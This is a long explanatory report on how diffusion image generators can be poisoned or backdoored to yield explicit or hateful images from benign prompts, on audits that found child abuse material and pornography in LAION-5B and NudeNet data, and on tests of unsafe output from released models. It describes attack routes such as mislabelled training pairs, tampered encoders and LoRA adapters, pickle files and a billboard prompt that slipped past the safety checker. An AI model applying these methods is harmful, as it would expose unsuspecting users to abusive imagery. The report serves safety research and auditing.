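# Poisoning diffusion models to produce explicit or disturbing imagery from benign prompts

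## How image generators learn, and where they can be corrupted

A text-to-image generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Researchers studying how these generators go wrong mostly use Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learns in training), change them and share the changed copy. Users may therefore be running a copy that someone has tampered with.

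A corrupted image generator can produce an unsafe image (one that is sexually explicit, violent, disturbing or hateful) from a benign prompt, which has no sexual, violent or hateful meaning. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) altered Stable Diffusion so that it produced hateful memes from the prompt "a photo of a cat". Careless data collection can also lead to unsafe images, even without an attacker.

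### From prompt to picture

A checkpoint, meaning a complete set of model weights, has several parts. The repository for CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (CompVis is the Munich research group behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion) has separate folders for a text encoder, a denoiser, an image decoder and a safety checker. The model uses them in that order to process a prompt such as "a photo of a cat".

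A small program splits the prompt into tokens, and the text encoder computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Stable Diffusion borrows its encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers kept this encoder fixed while they trained the denoiser, which learned to draw from one particular set of vectors. Changing the vector for "cat" therefore changes the picture, even if the denoiser stays the same.

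The denoiser starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation this takes by running the process on a compressed image instead of on pixels. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-by-512 colour picture to a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers per cell, about a fiftieth of the original data.

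The prompt steers each step through the cross-attention layers. Every position in the grid produces a query vector (Q), and every token produces a key (K) and a value (V). The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The closer a position's query lies to a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into that position. Researchers can plot these weights as maps. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots them for "bear" and "bird" in Google's Imagen generator, and in *A-STAR* (2023) the map for "cat" covers the part of the picture where the cat appears. If the value attached to "cat" carries the wrong features, that is where they will turn up.

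A further calculation, called guidance, strengthens the prompt's hold. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction = empty + g · (prompted − empty)

with g above 1. The sample code on CompVis' model card sets g to 7.5. The formula magnifies whatever training has tied to the words, whether the tie is right or wrong.

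After the last step, the image decoder expands the grid into pixels, and a classifier called the safety checker inspects the finished image. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the checker's method from its source code. It computes a CLIP vector for the image and measures the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored ones, each representing an unwanted concept. If any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker blacks out the image. All 17 concepts are sexual, so the checker is not designed to detect violence or hateful symbols.

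Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the cross-attention design with a transformer that processes text and image together, but the prompt still enters through a text encoder. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrained the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to suppress nudity, then loaded two of them into FLUX without further training. Much of the suppression carried over. This change was meant to be protective, but a harmful change to an encoder could presumably transfer the same way.

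### What training teaches

Training needs captioned pictures. The developers' program compresses a picture to a grid z₀, picks a random time t, and mixes in random noise ε that it has generated itself:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The factor aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so a late zₜ is almost pure noise. The denoiser receives zₜ, t and the encoded caption c, and outputs a guess ε̂ at the noise. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the average squared error:

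L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

This loss does not depend on whether the caption is true. If someone labels a hateful cartoon "a photo of a cat", the loss falls only if the denoiser predicts the noise whose removal leaves the cartoon. At large t the grid holds almost no trace of the cartoon, so the caption is the best clue available, and training strengthens the association between "cat" and the cartoon's lines and colours. Generation also starts at large t. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *What Lurks Within?* that the prompt influences the early steps most and the later ones much less.

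The squared error also explains why the mix of data matters. The prediction that minimises it is the average of the noise over all training examples that fit the noisy grid and the caption. Genuine cat photos shift this average towards cats. In Wu and colleagues' basic attack, the added training used only mislabelled pairs, so there were no genuine cat photos to offset them.

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. For Stable Diffusion v1-1, it took 431,000 steps on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of roughly five billion captioned images from the web. CompVis trained v1-1 further to make v1-2, then trained v1-2 further to make both v1-3 and v1-4. All three later versions would have inherited a wrong association in v1-1, although later training might have weakened it.

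Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set, usually to add a subject or style. Doing this to every weight is expensive and yields a file as large as the original. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, but at r = 32 its correction needs only 64,000 numbers. Yuan and colleagues give the size of a LoRA adapter of that rank for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as about 25 MB, compared with about 5 GB for the full model. Users load the adapter on top of a checkpoint they already have.

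In its simplest form, merging needs no training. A user takes two checkpoints with the same architecture and averages their weights, perhaps 70% of one and 30% of the other. Researchers have also tried more sophisticated methods. Hugging Face's model card *sd1.4 text* describes a model for one such study, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 whose makers fine-tuned only the denoiser and froze the encoder and decoder. A merged model draws on both originals, including any faults that their makers did not mention.

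### Where the cat can go wrong

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers by what they control. An attacker who controls training data can change the picture paired with the caption "a photo of a cat". The attacker may not need to break into anything, because dataset publishers often distribute lists of web addresses instead of images, and whoever buys a listed domain can replace what it serves.

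An attacker who controls the weights can corrupt the model more directly, either by shifting the encoder's vector for "cat" towards another concept or by altering the denoiser matrices that compute keys and values from that vector. The attacker can then upload the result as an ordinary checkpoint. The decoder is a less promising target because it never receives the prompt.

An adapter makes the same kind of change in a smaller file. LoRA updates usually go into the attention layers, where the prompt influences the image, and a user who wants a watercolour style also gets everything else in the update BA. Yuan and colleagues found that Civitai, a popular site for sharing such files, relies mainly on tags that uploaders supply. In a merged model, a prompt for a cat may produce the wrong image because of a parent checkpoint that the user has never heard of.

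People tend to forget that program code is also an entry point. Altered code could replace "cat" with another word before the prompt reaches the encoder, or skip the safety checker, and inspecting the weights would reveal neither change. Weight files can carry code as well. The safety-checker folder of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* has the same weights in both pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file, and safetensors, which stores only the numbers and their labels.

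### Did the user ask for it?

In every case above the user wanted a cat, but Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, who wants to get around restrictions on its output. Rando and colleagues, for example, deliberately requested nudity by asking for a street billboard that showed a naked man. The harmless street scenery moved the picture's CLIP vector away from the checker's stored concepts, and about half of the attempts got past the checker.

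Poisoning means deliberately changing the training data or the training itself so that a model learns a behaviour its users do not want. Wu and colleagues' cat example is the standard case. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word or character. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such attacks, describes a type in which a model asked for a dog produces a cat if the prompt contains the trigger, and a dog otherwise.

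The two overlap. Wu and colleagues wanted the meme to appear only for their chosen prompt, which amounts to a backdoor with an everyday sentence as its trigger. In their first attempt, prompts for dogs, trucks and airplanes also produced the meme. This spread of a poisoned behaviour to prompts the attacker did not target is called spillover.

Contamination is harmful material that enters the training data without anyone intending an attack. CompVis' model card warns that LAION-5B contains adult material and that the model is not fit for products without further safety measures. Learned bias can come from ordinary pictures alone, if some kinds far outnumber others. The same card reports that the model's output often defaults to white and Western cultures, and attributes this to training data captioned mainly in English.

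Backdoors slightly complicate the dividing question of whether the user wants the offensive picture. Lin and colleagues point out that someone could use a backdoor to get such pictures past a safety filter, in which case the person who types the trigger wants the result. The same corrupted checkpoint can therefore produce offensive pictures both for users who want them and for users who don't expect them.

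### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of test images that a stated classifier labels as showing what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on choices that a headline figure doesn't show, including the rule for counting successes and the choice of classifier. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue, mainly from jailbreaks, that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. For example, an attack that works on one in twenty independent tries scores 5% if researchers count single tries, and 92% if they count a success whenever any of 50 tries works. Farashah and colleagues ran the same set of FLUX images through two classifiers, and the first flagged 67.90% while the second flagged 11.50%.

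Some reported percentages are not success rates. Wu and colleagues report 81.34% for one meme, which is the average similarity between the generated pictures and the meme, not the share of pictures that showed it.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, asks whether a model's pictures still look realistic as a group. An image-recognition network reduces each picture to a feature vector, and the score compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the generated and real sets:

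FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A score for a whole group of images can easily miss damage confined to one prompt. In Wu and colleagues' test on 2,000 everyday captions, unaltered Stable Diffusion scored 40.404, where lower is better. Their basic attack raised the score to 91.853 for one meme, an increase any careful buyer would notice. After a refined attack with a different meme, the model scored 40.432, but "a photo of a cat" still produced the meme.

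The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the picture and the prompt; some papers multiply it by 100. The score varies little. Farashah and colleagues tried six settings of their method for concept erasure, which changes a model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Across the six, the CLIP score stayed between 30.01 and 30.97, while FID ranged from 42.63 to 52.65. A picture can also match its prompt well and still be unsafe, for example if it shows the requested cat with something obscene beside it.

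To measure nudity, most studies count exposed body parts with NudeNet, a detector that gives each part it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many of these detections are not what most people would call nudity. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which studies a different kind of generator that builds images from coarse to fine, reports 1,042 detections for its unprotected model, of which 711 are armpits, bellies or feet. Studies also use different confidence thresholds. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) counts detections above 0.6 and treats a bare belly as a failure, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 because lower ones produce false positives.

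In *VisualErase* (2026), the measured attack success rate depended heavily on the rule for counting an image as explicit. NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, gave rates of 19.5% and 30.5% for two attacks on a model after erasure. A stricter rule, which required recognisable explicit anatomy, gave zero for both. NudeNet can mistakenly flag male torsos, covered people and even suits of armour. In a check on 83 images, the stricter rule raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 explicit ones, so its zeros may be slightly too low.

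## Audits of training data: abuse imagery and pornography in LAION-5B and other sets

The German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) built LAION-5B, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. It took image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt text is the description that web authors write for people who can't see an image, and LAION used it as the caption. LAION kept a pair if the CLIP vectors of the image and caption were similar enough, so a pornographic image with a fitting caption passes as easily as any other well-captioned image.

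LAION publishes only a list of links, each with a caption, the image's dimensions and a classifier's estimate of how likely the image is to be unsafe. Outsiders can inspect the list, but some of the linked images will no longer be online when they do.

### Pornography behind ordinary words

An early audit covered LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with 414 million image-text pairs. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed harmless words such as "big", "Aunty" and "Nigerian" into the search portal that LAION had released with the data. The searches brought up pictures from pornographic websites, although LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images were unsafe.

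The portal ranks images by CLIP similarity, so the results could have reflected CLIP's associations more than the captions. The three researchers therefore searched the captions directly for three words. They counted how many of the matching pairs also had a sexual term in the caption or web address, and checked LAION's safety label for those pairs.

| Word in caption | Pairs | With a sexual term | Of these, labelled "unlikely" to be unsafe |
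|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 |

Birhane and her co-authors take the last column as a sign that LAION's label is unreliable, but it could also mean that their own test flagged too much. Their list of terms includes "hot" and "adult", and if the search matched fragments of words, every address containing "photo" would count because it contains "hot". The percentages are best read as rough. Still, the portal results leave little doubt that the dataset paired these words with a good deal of pornography, and such pairs matter most for benign prompts. Training on pornographic pictures captioned "Latina" works much like an unplanned version of Wu and colleagues' cat attack.

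*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hateful content becomes more common as datasets grow. It compared 3.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. A language classifier scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The share of captions scoring above 0.5 in at least one category was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The confidence intervals do not overlap, and comparing the top of the first with the bottom of the second still gives a relative increase of about 12%.

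Size may not be the reason, because LAION also loosened its similarity filter from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two sets. The researchers also suggest that the larger crawl may have reached worse parts of the web. The absolute rates depend heavily on the classifier, which gave a partisan sentence about taxes and illegal immigrants a hate score of 0.902. The audit also covered only text, and some of the most toxic captions accompanied inoffensive pictures. This is nearly the reverse of the problem with benign prompts, since a model trained on a cat photo with a hateful caption learns little about drawing hateful pictures of cats.

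### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

By 2023 people in the field had been saying for some time that LAION's data contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* cites public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility as early as 2021. Nobody had counted how much there was, which David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, attributed to the law in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He explained that researchers may not legally search for such material, and anyone who comes across it must report it.

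Thiel began his audit in September 2023, after an outside tip. He published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He combined several detection methods, and no one at Stanford had to view the images.

Thiel submitted image URLs from LAION-5B to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image, computes a perceptual hash and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when an image is resized or recompressed. PhotoDNA accepts about five URLs a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and LAION's own classifier scores.

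Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff have permission to examine such images. The staff removed false matches, which mattered because the next step searched for images similar to the matches, and a false one would have led to more irrelevant images.

That next step was a nearest-neighbour search. Each image in LAION-5B has a CLIP vector, and images with similar content have similar vectors. For every confirmed match, Thiel retrieved the closest other entries and sent those to PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* relays an example from one segment of the data, in which 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them. The 88 included 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times. Roughly one in 22 of the candidates still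 online was a match, a high rate for a dataset of more than five billion entries.

PhotoDNA only recognises images that child-protection bodies have already catalogued. To find new material, Thiel ran unmatched images through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and passed the highest-scoring ones to C3P. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) also gave him access to a list of cryptographic hashes, which he compared with the hashes in LAION's metadata. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes, so this check misses every altered copy, but it requires no downloads and works even when an image's link is dead.

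Outside bodies validated 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected items in the final count. The other 2,218 are not necessarily errors, since C3P confirmed matches "where possible", according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

### A floor and a ceiling

The 1,008 validated items amount to about one entry in 5.8 million. Thiel considers this an undercount, because about 30% of the links he checked were dead and illegal material probably disappears from the web faster than the rest. He had also examined only a selected part of the data, and his main tool could not recognise uncatalogued images. He told Hendrix that the true figure was at least 30% higher, and his gut feeling was that it was two to five times higher.

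When LAION (2024) announced a cleaned dataset, it reported comparing the hashes of its entries with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with further hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this number a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then, and says it refutes claims of many thousands of links.

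The two sides are partly counting different things. LAION's ceiling covers only exact copies of material that its partners had catalogued by July 2024, so it leaves out resized copies and uncatalogued images. An estimate of how much illegal material the list leads to today should exclude dead links, but an estimate of what Stable Diffusion was trained on in 2022 should include any that still worked then. LAION computed its image hashes in early 2023, presumably from files that were still online, so 2,236 looks more like another floor for the training data, though a somewhat uncertain one because it includes suspected items that no outside body confirmed.

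### Cleaning the list, and the models already trained

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. It complained that it had learned of them from a Bloomberg reporter, not from Stanford, although the researchers had known for weeks.

Deleting only the bad entries, as Thiel had expected someone could do, would have created a directory of abuse images, because the list sat in public repositories that record every change. LAION obscured the deletions by removing millions of other entries at the same time. Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs, comes in two versions. The "research" version drops the 2,236 matched links, which LAION's staff never opened, and some 65 million other entries that had both a high unsafe score and a suspicious caption. The "research-safe" version drops about 176 million entries,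 including most of the pornography. Anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new list without learning which entries were illegal.

This cleverly solves a narrow problem, but the research version still contains a lot of adult material, and LAION strongly advises against building products on either version.

Nobody can take an image back out of a trained model in this way. Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safety measures. In December 2023 he guessed that there were thousands of such models and knew of none that a platform had removed. By the following September, the company Runway had taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies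 people had already downloaded, and Yuan and colleagues were still using version 1.5 as a reference in 2025.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left images with high unsafe scores out of its training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that other researchers soon obtained explicit pictures from it anyway.

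### Later finds, and a count that misled almost everyone

Thiel scanned only LAION's data, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, which left open whether other collections contained similar material. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, reported on the images used to train NudeNet, the field's usual nudity detector. Among more than 700,000 images, C3P found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims the authorities had already identified.

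That is about one image in a thousand, far above the rate in LAION-5B, which is unsurprising because the collection came partly from pornography sites. This figure is also an undercount, since C3P did not look for previously unknown material. The set had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found over 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used only the detector or a related model. NudeNet does not generate images, so the finding is not direct evidence about generators, but it does mean that researchers trying to make image models safer had unknowingly been sharing abuse images.

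Amazon's figure is the largest on record and the hardest to interpret. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, says that NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Most came from Amazon, which had checked outside data gathered for AI training against hashes of known abuse images. Amazon says it removed the material before training.

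NCMEC's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for AI-generated images, users' requests and old photographs in training data. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn attributes to this checkbox the public's mistaken belief, held for months, that the reports reflected a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, and by its own account none of its reports involved an AI-generated image.

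It is not clear how many of Amazon's hundreds of thousands of reports involved abuse images. Amazon deliberately used a loose matching threshold and acknowledges "a high percentage of false positives". It gave NCMEC almost no information about where the files came from, and NCMEC calls the reports useless for investigators. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. Thiel's 1,008 validated items are much better evidence than Amazon's reports, which were not validated.

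Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected material. Meta scans too but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. NCMEC described the volumes from companies other than Amazon as very small. Outsiders cannot check these statements because the datasets are private. LAION's problem became public because its dataset was open, and Thiel suspects that closed datasets have the same problem to varying degrees.

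### What the law lets researchers test

Thiel and LAION both dealt with the legal restrictions by matching hashes and leaving any viewing to authorised bodies. Britain has since created a way to permit some testing, though of models rather than datasets. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a program made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The offence was not yet in force at Royal Assent. According to the government's factsheet, the Act also lets ministers allow selected organisations to hold such generators for purposes like testing what they can do.

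The factsheet does not extend this defence to searching datasets. An auditor repeating Thiel's work on another dataset would probably still need the same indirect arrangement with PhotoDNA and a body such as C3P.

### From presence to cause

Thiel's audit established that certain files were listed in LAION-5B, but not that they affected any model's output. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on only parts of LAION-5B. Of the 1,714 entries that LAION matched using Thiel's hashes, 788 were in the English part, and the rest were in parts with other languages or no language that LAION could identify. The total also doesn't show what the captions said, and a picture is most likely to affect the output for a benign prompt if its caption shares words with that prompt.

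The most direct way to show that suspect images affect a model's output would be to train two models, identical except that only one has those images in its training data, and compare what they generate. This is an ordinary experiment with mislabelled cartoons, but with abuse images it would mean possessing illegal material and probably producing more.

A model might be able to produce abuse imagery without training on any, by combining what it learned about children from ordinary photographs with what it learned about sex from adult pornography. Generators can combine things they have rarely or never seen together. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel writes that the abuse images in the training data may not have changed the output drastically beyond what such combination allows, but that they likely do "still exert influence". He worries particularly about repeated copies, which make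 a model more likely to reproduce a specific picture and therefore a specific victim.

Creţu and colleagues assume that a model can combine children and explicit material it learned from separate images, and therefore that developers must remove one or the other from a dataset as well as any abuse images. They tested removing children, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. The best of more than 20 automated detection methods found only 94% of the children. Models trained on the filtered data needed just a few more attempts than unfiltered ones to draw a child wearing glasses, though the children looked older. Later fine-tuning removed what little protection the filtering gave.

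This is good evidence against relying on such filters. It is weaker evidence that models can combine concepts they learned separately, because the imperfect filter left some children in the data, perhaps including some with glasses. Glasses are also a small addition to a face, so a model might add them more easily than it could make other combinations. Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data included ordinary pictures of children, adult pornography and, very probably, some abuse images, so one cannot tell from its output which of the two explanations is right, or how much each contributed.

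## Tests of released models: unsafe and sexualised images from ordinary prompts

Since 2022, several groups have measured how often released models that nobody had attacked produce unsafe or sexualised images. These tests are needed because finding pornography in a training set does not show how much of it a model will generate. The rates range from under 1% for captions of everyday scenes to more than 75% for the prompt "japanese body".

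Most of these tests used 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The figures are still relevant here because many attack experiments start from the same versions.

### Everyday captions

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, tested four open models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, the closely related Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini, and an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL·E 2. To decide what to count as unsafe, they generated 12,141 images from prompts likely to produce unsafe content, grouped the 4,840 that an existing detector flagged, and sorted the groups by hand into five categories (sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political). The political category is an odd inclusion and raises the totals somewhat, since 3% to 6% of the images from Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion fell into it.

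They then trained a classifier on these categories and gave each model four sets of prompts, generating three images per prompt. Three of the sets were likely to produce unsafe images: toxic posts from the forum 4chan, user prompts from the image site Lexica that matched unsafe keywords, and explicit phrases inserted into a popular template. The fourth set contained captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

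| Prompt set | Prompts | Unsafe images, Stable Diffusion | Unsafe images, average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 30 | 68.89% | 50.56% |
| Lexica | 404 | 39.27% | 27.72% |
| 4chan | 500 | 18.13% | 15.83% |
| MS COCO captions | 500 | 0.27% | 0.50% |

The paper's headline figure is that 14.56% of all the images were unsafe. This doesn't show how often users would see unsafe images, because about two thirds of the images came from the three troublesome prompt sets. Only the bottom row covers benign prompts, for which four of Stable Diffusion's 1,500 images (0.27%) were unsafe.

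Even the count of four may be too high. Roughly a quarter of the researchers' own test images were unsafe, and 13% of the classifier's alarms on that set were false. False alarms make up a larger share when unsafe images are rare. The team checked the pictures flagged from everyday captions and found that some were unsafe, including one from a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's bosom, which partly invites such an image. The classifier also misses about a fifth of unsafe images, so the true rate could be above or below 0.27%, but it was very probably below 1%.

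### Prompts that no word filter would catch

Many prompts fall between everyday captions and openly harmful requests. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 4,703 of these, all written by real users of Stable Diffusion, in a set called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"). Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, ranging from 34% for prompts in the harassment and illegal activity categories to 52% for those in the shocking images category. One of the two detectors used to classify the images is oversensitive. The researchers estimated the false-positive rate at roughly 9%, which would lower the overall figure to about a third.

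The team built I2P by searching Lexica for 26 unsafe keywords and taking the prompts behind the closest pictures, up to 250 for each keyword. Lexica's search compares the keyword with the picture, so a prompt entered the set because it had already produced something that looked unsafe. Many of the users may have wanted such a picture, since a person can ask for a gruesome painting without using a toxic word. I2P is good evidence that filtering words in prompts won't keep unsafe images out, but it can't serve as a baseline for how often benign prompts go wrong.

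### Women, by nationality

Schramowski and colleagues also generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using the nationality followed by "body" as the prompt. They chose this wording because it is ambiguous, and a web search for such a phrase can return flags and comparisons of average physiques. NudeNet flagged nudity in 35% of the images on average, and in over 75% for "japanese body".

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found a related bias by accident while studying whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws when asked for "a person". They noticed that requests for women from Latin America kept returning the safety checker's black squares. They generated 50 images per country with the prompt "a front-facing photo of a woman from" followed by the country's name. A detector estimated the probability that each image was "sexy",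 a class for images that are sexually explicit but not pornographic.

The average was 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.62 for Mexico, 0.39 for India, 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for Britain. For "a man" it was 0.04. Requests for front-facing photos of American and European women mostly produced headshots, while the pictures of Latin American women emphasised breasts and hips.

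These figures are average scores, not shares of images, and the exact values look unreliable. The detector splits a total probability of 1 among five classes, so the averages for any two classes should not add up to more than 1, but Colombia's are 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral". The broad ordering is more believable because the two researchers also checked the images by eye.

Japan is at the top of Schramowski's list but has the lowest of the scores that Ghosh and Caliskan single out, at 0.13. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, with different text encoders and training data, and measured different things. Asking for a portrait is also very different from asking for a "body". The rest of the prompt evidently matters a great deal, and neither list is a fixed ranking of how Stable Diffusion portrays nationalities.

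### Sexual objectification bias in CLIP

In psychology, sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts. In psychologists' experiments, people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to women they see this way. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, adapted three such experiments to nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M.

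For the emotion test they used a set of photographs made for research on objectification. It shows ten white women, each with neutral, angry, sad and happy expressions, and each both in a black shirt and in a black bra. The test asks whether phrases that name the emotion lie closer to the clothed pictures than to the others. For any image w, the researchers computed

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

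where a runs over the vectors of 30 phrases such as "a photo of an angry woman", and b over the same phrases without "angry". The effect size is

d = (mean s(x) − mean s(y)) / (standard deviation of s over all the images)

with x running over 20 clothed pictures and y over 20 partly clothed ones. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A second test compared 20 pictures of female professionals with 20 of male professionals, all non-sexualised and taken from Google image searches. The *a* phrases described the person as a sexual partner and the *b* phrases as a member of the profession, so a positive *d* means that the women's pictures lie closer to the sexual phrases, relative to the professional ones, than the men's pictures do.

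| Test | Models with a significant positive effect | Largest d | d for CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, strong expression | 7 of 9 | 1.37 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Sadness, strong expression | 5 of 9 | 1.61 | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Happiness, strong expression | 2 of 9 | 1.26 | −1.08 |
| Business executives | 8 of 9 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Doctors | 7 of 9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Scientists | 3 of 9 | 0.65 | −0.07 (not significant) |

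The last column deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14 shows no significant effect for anger or sadness, and a large effect in the opposite direction for happiness. It does associate professional women with sex, strongly for doctors. The claim that CLIP separates objectified women from their emotions therefore holds for most of the models tested, but not for ViT-L/14.

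The team also used a captioning program built on CLIP to generate 1,000 captions for each photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partly clothed. Maps of the pixels that most affected how closely CLIP matched a picture to a phrase highlighted only the face for clothed women, but the face and chest for partly clothed women.

The generation test used prompts that gave only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy", with 100 images per prompt. It covered Stable Diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP, an older system that adjusts a picture until its CLIP vector matches the prompt's. For the "girl" prompts, a detector classed up to 73% of the images from VQGAN-CLIP and up to 42% of those from Stable Diffusion as sexualised. For the "boy" prompts, neither system exceeded 9% at any age.

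For ethical reasons, nobody looked at the images for ages under 18, so those rates come from software alone. The researchers checked the detector against two human raters on VQGAN-CLIP's images for age 18. The raters judged 75% and 88% of the female images sexualised, while the detector flagged 47%. For the male images, the raters' figures were 9% and 12%, and the detector's was 3%. The detector therefore undercounted for both sexes, and the gap between the sexes also appeared in the human ratings.

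### Newer models

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested two more recent open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. F-Lite's developers trained it only on images labelled safe for work. The prompts described the looks of men, women and non-binary people in positive, neutral or negative terms, such as "a man with grey hair" or "a man with a hooked nose". Sixty women and non-binary people living in Britain rated 1,200 of the images on a six-point scale from safe for work to not safe for work, with three raters per image.

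About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale. The paper describes this as 22% of images containing explicit content, which overstates the result because the question covered anything sexualised as well as nudity. The ratings for the two models did not differ significantly, so the clean training set seems to have made little difference.

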